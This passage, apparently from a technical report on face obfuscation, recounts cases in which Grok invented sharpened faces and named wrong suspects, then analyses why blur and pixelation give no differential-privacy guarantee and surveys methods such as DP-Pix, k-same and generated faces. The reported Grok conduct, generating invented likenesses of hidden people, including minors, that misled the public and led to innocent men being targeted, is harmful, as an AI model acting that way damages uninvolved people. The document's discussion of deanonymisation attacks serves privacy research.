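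The sharpened versions differed from the originals and from one another. According to PolitiFact, Grok replaced the flag design on the man's clothing with a white patch of random shapes, and in one version made him look like Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. CBS News found an image that made the 22-year-old suspect look much older. A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of the pictures as a "much clearer image", then added that it appeared to be AI-enhanced.

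CBS News also found ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before officials released the name. Grok later posted a correction, but the wrong person's name and face were already circulating. X did not respond to questions about the false information.

In January 2026, users asked Grok to "unmask" an immigration agent who had shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes how the invented face spread along with a name of unclear origin. At least two men with that name, a gun-shop owner in Missouri and a newspaper publisher in Minnesota, became targets of public anger, though neither had any link to the shooting. Reporters later identified the agent as someone else. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that such enhancement tends to hallucinate facial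 details, so the result can look clear but be useless for identification.

Weeks later, users asked Grok to reveal faces hidden in photographs from the US government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The investigative group Bellingcat counted 31 such requests between 30 January and 5 February, many involving children and young women, and 27 of them produced an image, according to Landymore's *Creeps Are Using Grok to Unblur Children's Faces in the Epstein Files*. Some of the invented faces were believable and others were absurd. One post with such a request had more than 17.6 million views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026).

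Black boxes covered many of these faces. A box removes every pixel of the face, so the tool could work only from the hair, body and surroundings, and any likeness to the real person would have been close to chance. Users could not tell from the output that a face was invented, because it looks as finished as a restored one.

X did not reply to Bellingcat, but after the group's inquiry Grok did not answer 14 of the 16 further requests that Bellingcat found, and one of Grok's replies cited the privacy of minors. These refusals apply only to Grok and would not stop somebody from running a restoration program on their own computer.

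Weston (2026), in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*, reported that the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, ended the use of AI to enhance suspect photographs in September 2026. The office had published an altered picture in connection with a break-in at a speedway, and later took it down.

That month, police in Auckland sharpened a photograph of a recovered bass guitar because it looked too blurry. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026) reports that the tool added the logo of Squier, a budget brand, to a Fender worth 4,299 New Zealand dollars. Commenters noticed because the logo didn't match the price. Viewers would have no similar clue that an unknown suspect's nose or jaw had been invented.

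### Narrowing a search, and the cost of a wrong match

Restored faces can still help an investigator who treats them as leads. *HDRFace* suggests generating several candidates and choosing among them by how consistent their identity is. An investigator could restore the face twenty times from different starting noise. Features that change between versions, such as the shape of the mouth, are invented or at least uncertain. Features that stay the same may come from the picture or from a bias that all twenty versions share.

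The investigator can then search a gallery with each version and see whether the same name keeps coming first. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) found that agreement on the first-ranked person is a better sign than a high similarity score that the person searched for is in the gallery. Its experiments used blurred and very small faces, not restored ones. They also showed that the quality of the searched picture mattered far more than the make-up of the gallery. Agreement among twenty restorations of one poor picture would count for less, because the restorations are not independent evidence.

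As with recognition attacks, a match is weaker evidence when the gallery is larger. Software that wrongly matched one stranger in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false matches in a search of a million people, and at most one correct match. Even with a short list of suspects, every match is false if the right person is not on it.

CNN Indonesia's *AI Bikin Orang Tak Bersalah Dipenjara Berbulan-bulan* ("AI gets innocent people jailed for months", 2026) reports that facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of two men in the United States. Restoring an obscured face before running facial recognition adds another source of error. A witness who has seen the sharp, invented face may also later remember it instead of the face at the scene, and so fail to catch a false match. Investigators can reduce this risk by keeping restored pictures away from witnesses and by requiring evidence that does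 not depend on the face, such as phone records or a fingerprint, before they make an arrest.

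## Why none of the three filters has a privacy guarantee

Every attack described so far works at some filter settings and fails at others, but a publisher needs a setting at which all attacks fail. Reilly and Fan write in *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation* that blurring and pixelation "do not provide quantifiable privacy guarantees". Under the standard definition of such a guarantee, a short argument shows that neither filter can have one at any setting. Noise can have a guarantee, but only if it is strong enough to wipe out the face.

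### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy compares what a method publishes for two neighbouring inputs, x and x′, which differ only in the part that has to stay secret. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in S] + δ

The number ε limits how much more likely any output can be with one input than with the other, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are 0, the output has the same distribution for either input.

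Researchers who ask embarrassing questions have long used a method of this kind. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Somebody with the embarrassing trait says "yes" three quarters of the time, and somebody without it one quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0. A listener who thought the trait was 50% likely and then hears "yes" can be 75% sure, and no analysis of the answer can increase that certainty.

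The limit applies whatever the attacker knew beforehand. If a method hid the whole face with ε = 1, a published picture could raise the confidence of the gang that suspects one of its twelve members is an informant from 8% to at most 20% for any one suspect, ignoring δ. The limit also survives any later processing, so a sharpening network could produce a crisp face from the picture but could not extract more about who was in it. Each further release weakens the limit, because its ε adds to the total.

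Someone still has to decide which pictures count as neighbours. Fan's *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy* treats two pictures of the same size as neighbours if they differ in at most m pixels. A pedestrian covers about 360 pixels in one of Fan's street scenes, and the eyes cover about 120 pixels in a small portrait. Hiding a whole face requires setting m to the number of pixels in the face.

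### Why pixelation and blur cannot have it

Pixelation and Gaussian blur are deterministic, which means that the same picture always gives the same result. Suppose such a filter F gives different results for two neighbouring pictures x and x′. Let S contain only the result F(x). The filter produces it with probability 1 from x and with probability 0 from x′, so the condition becomes

1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

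No finite ε helps, because e^ε multiplies a probability of zero. δ must therefore be 1, and every method meets the condition when δ = 1, including publishing the original photograph.

A deterministic filter can therefore pass only if all neighbouring pictures give the same result. Changing one pixel at a time can turn any picture into any other of the same size, and the result would have to stay the same at every step, so the filter would give the same result for all pictures of that size. Solid masking does this, and it passes with ε and δ both 0.

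In the row from the scanned page, the first block holds 200, 180, 40 and 60, which pixelation replaces with their average, 120. If the first pixel were 204, the average would be 121. An attacker who knows the other three pixels and sees 120 can therefore narrow the first one from 256 possible values to about four.

Placing the grid at random for each picture adds randomness but still gives no privacy guarantee. An all-black face stays black wherever the grid falls. If one pixel of that face is changed to white, the 16 × 16 block that contains it averages 255 ÷ 256, which the software rounds to 1. A mosaic with a 1 in it cannot have come from the all-black face, so δ has to be 1 again.

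Reilly and Fan also describe a looser definition, metric-based privacy, which multiplies ε by the distance between the two inputs. Similar faces must then be hard to tell apart, but very different faces can be easier to distinguish. Pixelation and blur fail this version too, because one face can have zero probability of producing another's output, and any finite multiple of zero is zero.

The proof shows only that an attacker who has narrowed the original down to two exact pictures can sometimes tell which one it was, not that a stranger can identify the person in every pixelated image.

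### How much noise a whole face needs

Added noise is random, so the argument above does not apply to it. The noise has to be matched to the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that the published values can change between neighbours. In a face of 92 × 112 pixels, each of the 10,304 pixels can change by up to 255 grey levels. Measured as the distance between two pictures, that gives

Δ = 255 × √10,304 ≈ 25,900

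Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, state the standard formula for the noise:

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε

The formula for σ holds for ε and δ between 0 and 1. With ε just under 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 125,000 grey levels, while pixel values range only from 0 to 255. After the software clipped the noisy values to that range, about eight of the 10,304 pixels would be grey and the rest would be pure black or pure white, almost regardless of the face.

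Balle and Wang prove that the standard formula adds more noise than necessary. Their exact condition is

Φ(Δ ÷ 2σ − εσ ÷ Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ ÷ 2σ − εσ ÷ Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. Solving it for the whole face brings σ down to about 97,000, which is no more usable.

They also prove that, for any δ of practical interest, ε is at least Δ² ÷ (2σ²), which gives a lower bound on ε even for noise chosen by eye. The table applies all three formulas, and its two columns of required noise use ε just under 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

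| Pixels that may change | Sensitivity Δ | σ, standard formula | σ, exact condition | Smallest possible ε if σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 1,240 | 950 | 3.3 |
| 16 (the default in Fan's experiments) | 1,020 | 4,940 | 3,800 | 52 |
| 360 (a pedestrian) | 4,840 | 23,400 | 18,000 | 1,170 |
| 10,304 (the whole face) | 25,900 | 125,000 | 97,000 | 33,500 |

Noise with σ = 100 makes a photograph look badly damaged, yet ε for the whole face is at least 33,500. With an ε that large, one face can be e^33,500 times as likely as another to produce the same noisy picture, a number with more than 14,000 digits. Clipping the values to the range 0 to 255 lowers ε, but it stays above 19,000. Even at σ = 1,900, ε without clipping is at least 93, so the guarantee is valid but too weak to be useful.

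The required noise is still large if neighbours are restricted to realistic pairs, such as two faces, which rules out the largest change, from an all-black picture to an all-white one. The two faces in the earlier noise example were about 2,030 apart, and under the standard formula, hiding which of them is in the picture still takes a σ of about 9,800.

Laplace noise, whose distribution has a sharper peak than a bell curve, needs a different measure of sensitivity, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Fan calculates this sensitivity as 255m, or 2.6 million for this face, and adds the noise after pixelating because the figure is so large.

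Video needs even more noise. Fan (2019) warns in *Differential Privacy for Image Publication* that protecting every frame separately quickly weakens the guarantee. With σ at 125,000, ε would rise from under 1 for one frame to about 21 for ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second. Keeping ε under 1 for all 300 frames would take a σ of about 2.2 million.

Balle and Wang suggest adding noise of the right strength and then denoising the result, because denoising makes it more accurate and cannot weaken the guarantee. When the noise is too weak to give a meaningful guarantee, the same denoising software works as an attack.

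### Why attack tests cannot fill the gap

Without a proof, publishers have to rely on tests. A successful attack shows only the minimum that a picture leaks, and when an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Tests could show the maximum only if the tester ran the best possible attack and knew it was the best.

When noise is added to one of two known pictures, an analyst can calculate the best attack for telling which picture was used, because the software draws the noise from a known bell curve. Pixelation and blur have no such known source of randomness. The variation comes from the light, the angle and the person's expression when the photo was taken, and nobody has an exact description of it. The best attack on a pixelated image is therefore unknown.

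The privacy score depends on which attacker the testers choose. Todt and colleagues compare four. The first uses naive recognition, and the second uses parrot recognition, which alters the known faces too. The third uses a program built to undo one particular method at known settings. Their own attacker treats the method as a black box, but can feed clear pictures into it and learn from the pairs of clear and altered pictures. None of the four has every advantage at once, but a real attacker could, since anyone with the code and the settings can also make the pairs.

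Small choices in how a test is run also change how large a leak it measures. Todt and colleagues ran three recognition programs on faces they had restored. On average, the programs were right 49.2% of the time when comparing the restored faces with clear photographs, and 27.1% when comparing them with altered ones. A tester who had tried only the altered photographs would have reported a little over half of the leak.

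Testers can make such errors less likely by choosing easy conditions for the attacker. Todt and colleagues use sharp, high-quality portraits, assuming that a method that protects those will also protect poorer pictures. This approach does not account for attackers with better software.

A score for one picture also does not carry over to another with the same setting, because the result depends on the size of the face, the gallery, the attacker's prior and any other pictures of the same person. Published pictures can remain available after the tests, and later software can succeed where earlier software failed, as Revelio did on strong blur.

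### Hiding a person among similar people

Differential privacy counts only the randomness in the method. A weaker kind of claim also counts the variation between photographs of the same person. Geumlek and Chaudhuri (2019) developed the idea for data such as commuting routes in *Profile-Based Privacy for Locally Private Computations*. Each person or group has a profile, the distribution their data come from. The publisher lists the pairs of profiles that must be hard to tell apart. For each of those pairs, no output may be more than e^ε times as likely under one profile as under the other.

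A filter can meet this definition without adding noise. Suppose a mosaic consists of one block, which is dark in 60% of Anna's photographs and in 40% of Ben's. If the publisher releases the block's exact shade, "dark" is 1.5 times as likely for Anna as for Ben, and "light" is 1.5 times as likely for Ben as for Anna, so ε is ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the block were always dark for Anna and always light for Ben, the publisher would have to report the wrong shade at random 27% of the time to reach ε = 1.

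The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Geumlek and Chaudhuri assume an attacker who knows every profile but has no other information about the particular photograph, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who also has a clear picture taken a second later. The profiles also have to be public, which for faces would mean publishing how each person tends to look. And the ε values do not add up in the usual way if the publisher processes the same observation more than once, as happens when a website offers the same photograph in several sizes.

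Mahloujifar and colleagues, whose group includes Chaudhuri, adapt the idea to faces in *Privacy Blur*. They measure how far apart two people's distributions P and Q are with the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(P, Q) = ln(Σ P(y)^α × Q(y)^(1−α)) ÷ (α − 1)

The sum runs over all possible pictures y. For Anna and Ben at order 2, the sum is 0.6² ÷ 0.4 + 0.4² ÷ 0.6 = 1.17, and the divergence is ln 1.17, or 0.15. A divergence of 0 means the distributions are the same. Higher orders give more weight to rare pictures that are much more likely for one person than for the other. At order 1 the formula becomes the average of ln(P ÷ Q), called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

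Two people are (α, ε)-indistinguishable if the divergence is at most ε in both directions. A filter has (N, α, ε)-profile-based privacy for a group if, after filtering, every member is (α, ε)-indistinguishable from at least N others. The formula that Mahloujifar and colleagues print omits the filter because it compares the unfiltered distributions, but their explanation makes clear that they mean the filtered ones.

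They prove three simple results about what filters do to the divergence between two people:

- Exact Gaussian blur leaves it unchanged, because different pictures always give different blurred pictures.
- Pixelation leaves it the same or makes it smaller.
- Solid masking makes it zero for every pair.

The blur in a published file is never exact, because the software rounds the values, and rounding can make different pictures identical. For a real blurred file, the theory therefore gives the same result as for pixelation, which is that the divergence stays the same or falls. This holds for every filter, even one that does nothing, so it does not guarantee any privacy. *Shifted Composition I* (Altschuler and Chewi, 2023) lists this result among the standard properties of the divergence.

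Mahloujifar and colleagues expect pixelation to reduce the divergence in practice, and offer a model in which it does. In the model, each person's photographs vary around an average face, with bell-curve variation in every pixel. Pixelation removes any difference between two people's average faces that cancels out within a block and keeps the rest. If one face is darker than the other by the same amount throughout each block, pixelation removes none of the difference. The model is a rough guide to real faces, because lighting and pose change many neighbouring pixels together.

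### A bound that fails

The fourth result in *Privacy Blur* concerns pixelation followed by Gaussian noise on each block, the method called DP-Pix. If it were right, it would turn a simple distance between two people's photographs into a limit on the divergence:

D_α ≤ α × W₂² ÷ σ²

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance. To calculate it, one pairs one person's photographs with the other's so that the root-mean-square distance between paired photographs is as small as possible, and W₂ is that smallest distance. The paper states the bound without a proof, and the bound is false for orders above 1.

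A picture with a single block of 4 × 4 pixels is enough to show this. Ben's photographs are all identical. Anna's are identical to Ben's 99% of the time, but in one photograph out of a hundred every pixel is lighter by an amount s, with s² ÷ σ² = 20. In the tests in *Privacy Blur*, σ was about 10 grey levels, which would make s about 46. The distance between the lighter photograph and Ben's is 16 × s² when squared, so W₂² ÷ σ² is 0.01 × 16 × 20 = 3.2. At order 2, the bound is 2 × 3.2 = 6.4. The actual divergence is

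ln(0.9999 + 0.01² × e²⁰) ≈ 10.8

The same construction violates the bound at every order above 1 and for every block size, if the unusual photographs are rare enough and the shift is large enough relative to the noise. This matters for privacy because W₂ is an average, so it can be small even when one photograph in a hundred identifies Anna. When the lighter photograph is drawn, the published block is typically about 220 times as likely for Anna as for Ben.

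Altschuler and Chewi prove inequalities that lead to correct versions. Averaging over a b × b block shrinks distances by at least a factor of b, so the bound at order 1 becomes

D₁ ≤ W₂² ÷ (2b²σ²)

In the example this is 0.1. For higher orders, the largest shift has to replace the average one:

D_α ≤ α × W∞² ÷ (2b²σ²)

W∞ is the smallest possible value, over all pairings, of the largest distance within a pair. This gives 20 in the example, well above 10.8. A tighter inequality from the same paper gives 10.80, and the exact value is 10.79.

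Neither repair gives much of a guarantee for real faces. The order-1 bound is correct, but it is an average, so it can be as low as 0.1 even if one photograph in a hundred gives away the person's identity. The bound for higher orders depends on the least similar pair. With 16 blocks and the noise used in *Privacy Blur*, a single unavoidable pair whose blocks all differ by 100 grey levels makes the order-2 bound about 1,500.

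Measuring the divergence directly would be hard for the same reason. In the example, almost all of it comes from photographs that turn up one time in a hundred, and a collection with ten pictures of Anna would include no such photograph 90% of the time.

### Is differential privacy too strict for faces?

Mahloujifar and colleagues reply that differential privacy is stricter than a publisher needs to keep faces and number plates from being identified. It requires the published versions of any two faces to be nearly indistinguishable, so hardly anything about the face can remain, and a publisher who accepts that might as well cover the face with a black box. The impossibility proof also assumes the attacker has two exact candidate pictures, which somebody trying to identify a stranger in a street scene will not have.

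That is a fair point about strangers in street scenes. It is weaker for text, where an attacker can type every candidate and filter it exactly as the publisher did. It can also fail for faces. Someone who already has the original photograph, perhaps from a social network, could learn a great deal by matching it to a blurred copy in a collection of medical images. The disagreement is about whether a publisher can predict what attackers will know, which is hard for a picture that stays online for decades.

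A publisher that makes the weaker claim has to state its conditions, as in this invented example: "Among the 50,000 adults in this town, photographed by these cameras with faces reduced to 4 × 4 blocks, each person is (2, 0.5)-indistinguishable from at least 1,000 others, for one picture per person, against an attacker who has no other picture from the same day." The publisher would also have to explain how it estimated the divergence, how many photographs of each person it used, and how large the error could be.

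*Privacy Blur* does not give an N or an ε for any group of people. Mahloujifar and colleagues say that no general guarantee of this kind can hold for all data, because N and ε depend on who is in the group. People with unusual faces have fewer lookalikes, so a claim that held for most of the group could fail for them.

Even if a mosaic could belong to many people, it might not protect the person who needs it most. A gang looking for an informant among twelve suspects only has to compare the mosaic with those twelve. If the mosaic could also belong to 1,000 other people in town, but none of them is in the gang, it may still single out the informant.

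## Methods that do carry a guarantee, and their limits

Adding enough noise to each pixel to hide a whole face leaves only black and white specks. Averaging blocks of pixels first reduces the noise needed, because a single pixel barely changes the average of its block. Fan used this in 2018 to build DP-Pix, the first differentially private method for publishing individual pictures. It pixelates a picture and then adds a random number to each block.

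### How DP-Pix works

Suppose two pictures differ in at most m pixels, and both are pixelated in blocks of b × b pixels. Each of those m pixels can differ by up to 255 grey levels, but contributes only 1/b² of its value to its block's average. The two sets of block averages therefore differ by at most 255m/b² in total.

DP-Pix draws its noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of a value n is proportional to exp(−|n| ÷ s). The scale s is also the average size of the noise. If a block's average differs by d grey levels between the two pictures, any noisy value is at most e^(d ÷ s) times as likely for one as for the other. These factors multiply over the whole mosaic, so the exponents add up to at most 255m ÷ (b²s). Setting

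s = 255m ÷ (b²ε)

makes that total equal to ε, as differential privacy requires. With Fan's default settings (b = 16, m = 16 and ε = 0.5), s is about 32 grey levels. Noise on the individual pixels would need a scale of 8,160 for the same ε.

Fan tested DP-Pix on the 40 people whom a network had identified from plain mosaics 96% of the time. For each ε, Fan trained a network of the same design on noisy mosaics of eight portraits per person, then tested whether it could identify each person from the other two.

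| Stated ε (for 16 pixels) | Noise scale, in grey levels | ε for the eye area | ε for the whole face | Faces identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | none | none | 96.25% |
| 1 | 16 | 7.5 | 672 | 77.5% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 3.75 | 336 | 43.75% |
| 0.3 | 53 | 2.25 | 202 | 18.75% |
| 0.1 | 159 | 0.75 | 67 | 3.75% |

The stated ε covers a change of 16 pixels, a 4 × 4 patch, which might be enough to hide a mole. The eyes take up about 120 pixels in these portraits, so the ε for hiding them is about 7.5 times the stated one.

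If the whole face changes, each of the 42 block averages can change by 255 grey levels, for a total of 10,710. Dividing that total by the noise scale gives an ε 672 times the stated one. Counting the portrait's 10,304 pixels in groups of 16 gives a factor of 644 instead, because the blocks at the right-hand edge are only 12 pixels wide.

An all-black and an all-white face reach this limit. At the default setting, a mosaic with 255 in every block is e³³⁶ times as likely to be produced from the white face as from the black one, even after the software clips values to 0–255. Real faces are more alike. If two faces differ by 20 grey levels in every block, ε for that pair is 26 at the default setting and 5.3 under the strongest noise. Even with the strongest noise, a mosaic could be almost 200 times as likely to be produced from one face as from the other.

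### What the low attack rates mean

The 3.75% in the last row is close to the 2.5% expected from guessing, but the proof does not guarantee it. To prove that no attacker could name more than 3.75% of 40 equally likely people, the whole-face ε would have to be about 0.42, and here it is 67. The figure comes from testing one network, which correctly identified the person in three of 80 portraits. Its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

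Because the noise is random, a better attacker could also add it to each clear portrait thousands of times and train on all the results.

The stated ε also predicts the attack rate poorly. Reilly and Fan later ran a similar test on the same collection with 4-pixel blocks, and the network identified 68% of the faces at ε = 0.5, compared with 43.75% for Fan's 16-pixel blocks.

A publisher could set m to the number of pixels in the face, but at ε = 1 the noise scale would exceed 10,000 grey levels per block. Reducing the whole face to one block needs far less noise. Its single average can change by at most 255, so a noise scale of 255 gives an ε of 1 for the entire face. The result is a flat patch in an almost random shade of grey. A black box looks much the same, needs no noise and has an ε of 0.

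In 2019 Fan added DP-Blur, which runs DP-Pix with 4-pixel blocks and then blurs the result. Blurring afterwards cannot weaken the guarantee. Networks identified 88.75% of faces under plain blur, but only 17.5%, 7.5% and 1.25% under DP-Blur at ε = 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Fan describes the last result as worse than random guessing, but the network identified one portrait correctly while guessing would average two, so the difference could easily be chance. The whole-face ε is 644 times the stated one, about the same as for DP-Pix.

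Weak noise gives little protection in theory or in practice. Mahloujifar and colleagues tested a version of DP-Pix with Gaussian noise of about 10 grey levels on mosaics of 4 × 4 blocks. The ε of this version is at least 5,000 for a whole greyscale picture. Networks trained on these noisy mosaics correctly identified 80.9% of handwritten digits, compared with 83.5% without noise, and 49.2% of house-number digits, compared with 55.1%.

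### Guarantees that miss part of the picture

Reilly and Fan compared DP-Pix with three other methods, again training a network on each method's output. Two of them, DP-SVD and DP-Samp, also have an ε, but ε does not measure the same thing in each.

| Stated ε | DP-Pix | DP-Samp | DP-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 11% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 35% | 63% |
| 1 | 68% | 51% | 56% |
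| 10 | 81% | 83% | 60% |

DP-SVD uses singular value decomposition, which represents a picture as a sum of layers. Each layer is the product of a list of numbers for the rows of pixels, a list for the columns, and a strength called the singular value. DP-SVD keeps the strongest layers and adds noise to their singular values, but leaves their row and column lists unchanged.

With four layers, a 92 × 112 portrait has four noisy numbers and 816 noiseless ones. An attacker can decompose the published picture again and recover the lists, apart from rounding and clipping errors. This may be why the network identified between 56% and 63% of faces at every ε from 0.1 to 10. No finite ε applies to the picture as a whole, because a face with different lists could not have produced the same result.

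Croft, Sack and Shi (2021), in *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy*, also note that this leak is possible and that nobody had investigated it.

Snow sets a random share of the pixels to mid-grey and leaves the rest intact. Its ε is 0 and its δ is the share left intact. At a δ of 0.5, half of the pixels are unchanged, and the network identified 75% of the faces. This δ applies to a change in one pixel. If 16 pixels change, the chance that at least one stays visible is about 81% even at δ = 0.1, and for a whole face it is certain. To reduce δ to one divided by the number of pixels, Snow would have to grey out all but one of them.

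Noise of this kind is also easy to clean up. At δ = 0.8, iris-recognition software accepted 10% of the eye images treated with Snow. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, raised that to 77%.

DP-Samp groups the picture's grey levels into clusters, picks the most common level in each, and publishes a random sample of the pixels that have those levels, keeping each pixel in its true position. It then fills the gaps by interpolation. Reilly and Fan acknowledge that the clustering step uses the private picture without any noise.

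The sampling step also has a gap. If a grey level has a budget of ε = 0.25 and neighbouring pictures differ in one pixel, the rule allows DP-Samp to publish 22% of the pixels with that level. Suppose one of those pixels is white and alone in a dark area. If it were dark in the neighbouring picture, white could never appear there, so δ has to be about 0.22 instead of 0.

### Regions chosen from the private picture

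*A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (2025) describes a method that pixelates people with small blocks and the background with large ones, adding more noise to the small blocks in proportion to their greater sensitivity. The proof is correct if the regions are chosen without looking at the picture.

In practice, edge-detection or person-outlining software chooses the regions from the private picture itself, and the proof does not cover that choice. Changing a few pixels can move a block from one region to the other, so the published picture has large blocks where it would otherwise always have small ones. No finite ε covers this change. The method's compact file format also stores a noise-free map of the regions, which reveals the person's rough outline.

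The guarantee can also be weaker at the edges of the picture. When the height or width is not a multiple of the block size, the software fills the last blocks with mirrored copies of nearby pixels. In a picture 1,080 pixels high, the last row of 16-pixel blocks has only eight rows of real pixels. Those pixels can count twice in their block's average, which doubles the ε.

The method's test with ArcFace used 100 people and set m to 1, so the guarantee covered a change to a single pixel. At ε = 5, ArcFace identified up to 57% of the protected faces. With the same noise, a guarantee covering a whole face of 10,000 pixels would have an ε of 50,000.

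### Covering the whole face

Croft and colleagues propose a method that covers the whole picture without adding noise to the averages. It picks each output at random from a list of possibilities and favours those that look like the original:

probability of an output ∝ exp(ε′ × q)

Here q is a visual similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε′ is the share of ε that each choice receives. The software handles nine blocks at a time and allows four grey levels per block, which gives 4⁹ (262,144) possible outputs.

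With 16-pixel blocks, a colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels and a total ε of 1, ε′ is only 0.023, so a perfect likeness is 2.4% more likely than the worst possible output. Croft and colleagues compare methods at much larger values and treat an ε below 1,000 as strong privacy. They suggest that counting changed pixels may be the wrong way to measure privacy here, and leave the alternative for later work.

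Croft and colleagues also trained networks on noisy pictures of roughly 500 people. With 16-pixel blocks, the networks identified fewer than 2% of the faces at every noise level. They attribute this to the mosaic, which they say prevented identification even without noise. But the attack used only ten photographs of each person, while the network that identified 58% of 530 celebrities used over a hundred of each, as well as finer mosaics.

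Their other method adds Laplace noise to the features that a face generator uses to draw a person, and the result is always a realistic face. The guarantee depends on ε multiplied by the distance between two people's features, which ranges from 0 to 1. At ε = 300, if that distance is 0.01, one person can be up to e³ (about 20) times as likely as the other to produce the same result. At a distance of 0.1, the factor is e³⁰. Below an ε of about 300, training on obfuscated faces no longer helped the attacker.

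This guarantee covers only the features that receive noise. If a version preserves gender or facial expression, that information stays in the output unchanged. The generator is also limited to the people in its training set, fewer than 100 in every experiment, and has to approximate anyone else as a mixture of them.

### Video and repeated photographs

The ε values of separate releases add up, so a 300-frame video raises DP-Pix's default ε from 0.5 to 150 for any 16 pixels and from 336 to more than 100,000 for the whole face.

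If the person and the grid stay still, an attacker can average the 300 frames and correct for clipping, which reduces the noise from a standard deviation of 45 grey levels to about 2.6. The result is almost the plain mosaic. Keeping ε at 0.5 for the whole clip would require 300 times as much noise in every frame.

Fan suggests adding noise only to the first frame and pasting the same noisy face over the real one in every later frame. Copying a result that is already public causes no further privacy loss. However, the pasted face doesn't move when the person talks, and the real face appears in any frame where the software fails to detect it.

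### Averaging several people's faces

Newton, Sweeney and Malin developed k-same, a method that limits an attacker's success rate. It sorts a collection of portraits into groups of k similar faces and replaces each face with its group's average. Because all k people in a group get an identical picture, an attacker's chance of naming the right one is at most 1/k, or 20% for groups of five, however well they train a network.

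This limit assumes that the attacker has no other way to tell the k people apart. If the attacker knows that three of the five were abroad on the day of the photograph, the chance of a correct identification rises to 50%. If a gang is looking for an informant and only one of the five is a member, the gang can identify the informant. Newton's team acknowledged that the limit applies only to the face, not to clues elsewhere in the picture.

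The limit also fails when the same person appears in two releases. Suppose one website averages Anna's face with those of Ben, Carla, David and Emma, and another averages it with those of four different people, so that only Anna is in both groups. Croft and colleagues simulated this with two face generators that had 50 people in common. An attacker who combined the two results identified far more than 1/k of the people. The simulated attacker knew exactly who was in each group, which is the worst case.

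A differential privacy guarantee would weaken after the second release but still hold.

k-same is also awkward to use. It needs a batch of faces, whereas people upload photographs one at a time. Keeping a fixed collection to average with would put the same people into many groups, which makes the attack on overlapping groups easier.

### Solid masking and generated faces

Solid masking avoids these problems as long as the box covers the face. Its ε and δ stay 0 even over 300 frames or 300 releases. The guarantee does not extend to the hair, clothes and background, or to the size and position of the box.

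People dislike such boxes in shared photographs, so some tools paint an invented face over the gap. If the generator sees only the masked picture, the new face cannot reveal anything more about the old one than that picture does. Rosberg and colleagues describe DeepPrivacy, which comes close to this. It removes the face and generates another from the surroundings and five key points, such as the positions of the eyes. The guarantee does not cover the key points, which are ten numbers taken from the real face. The new face also has its own expression and gaze, so the method is unsuitable for studying, for example, how drivers watch the road.

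Other generators use the real face as input to copy its expression, and attackers have trained networks to reverse several of them. Rosberg and colleagues argue that the noise in their system, HYDRO, prevents this, because nobody can recover the generated face exactly without knowing the noise. But an attacker does not need an exact copy to identify the person.

HYDRO's training goal may also create a weakness. It pushes the new face's list of identity numbers as far as possible from the original list, and the farthest point is the original with every sign reversed. If training fully succeeded, an attacker could reverse the signs again to recover the original list and search for the person. Real outputs will be less extreme, but a trained attacker might still learn part of the relationship between the two lists.

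Yang and colleagues avoid this by drawing a new identity at random and making its list perpendicular to the original one, so that the recognition software rates the two as unrelated. However, their generator also receives a degraded copy of the real face and the positions of its features. They support their privacy claims with experiments, which cannot show how much of the real face passes through the generator.

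### Faces the detector misses

A guarantee for the covered region does not protect people whose faces the detector misses. If a detector finds 89% of faces, as Google's system did in 2009, and its misses are independent, it covers everyone in a group of ten only 31% of the time. At 99%, it does so 90% of the time, but a person who appears in 300 video frames would be covered in all of them only 5% of the time. In practice misses cluster, so some people stay covered throughout while others, perhaps in profile or half hidden, are missed repeatedly.

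Publishers can use the face detector's miss rate to decide whether to improve the detector or the filter first. Suppose an attacker can identify everyone whose face is uncovered and 5% of those whose face is under a mosaic. If the detector misses 1% of faces, the attacker identifies about 6% of people in total, and replacing the mosaic with solid boxes would remove most of that. If the detector misses 11%, the total is about 15%, and improving the detector would help more than replacing the mosaic.

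Fan notes that DP-Pix can skip the detection step, because it can be applied to the entire image. The guarantee then covers any 16 pixels in the image, but the whole scene becomes a noisy mosaic.

### What each method costs in model training

Publishers often choose blur because they expect it to do less harm to a dataset than a black box. Mahloujifar and colleagues tested this expectation by hiding the faces in training pictures in several ways. They trained a standard network to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and another to match the people in a photograph to points on a model of the human body.

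| Faces in the training pictures | ImageNet, top-1 accuracy | Body pose, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75.85% | 63.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 74.98% | 61.7 |
| Pixelation to one block | 75.36% | 61.2 |
| DP-Pix, 4 × 4 blocks, σ ≈ 10 | 75.33% | 61.4 |
| Solid masking | 75.09% | 61.0 |

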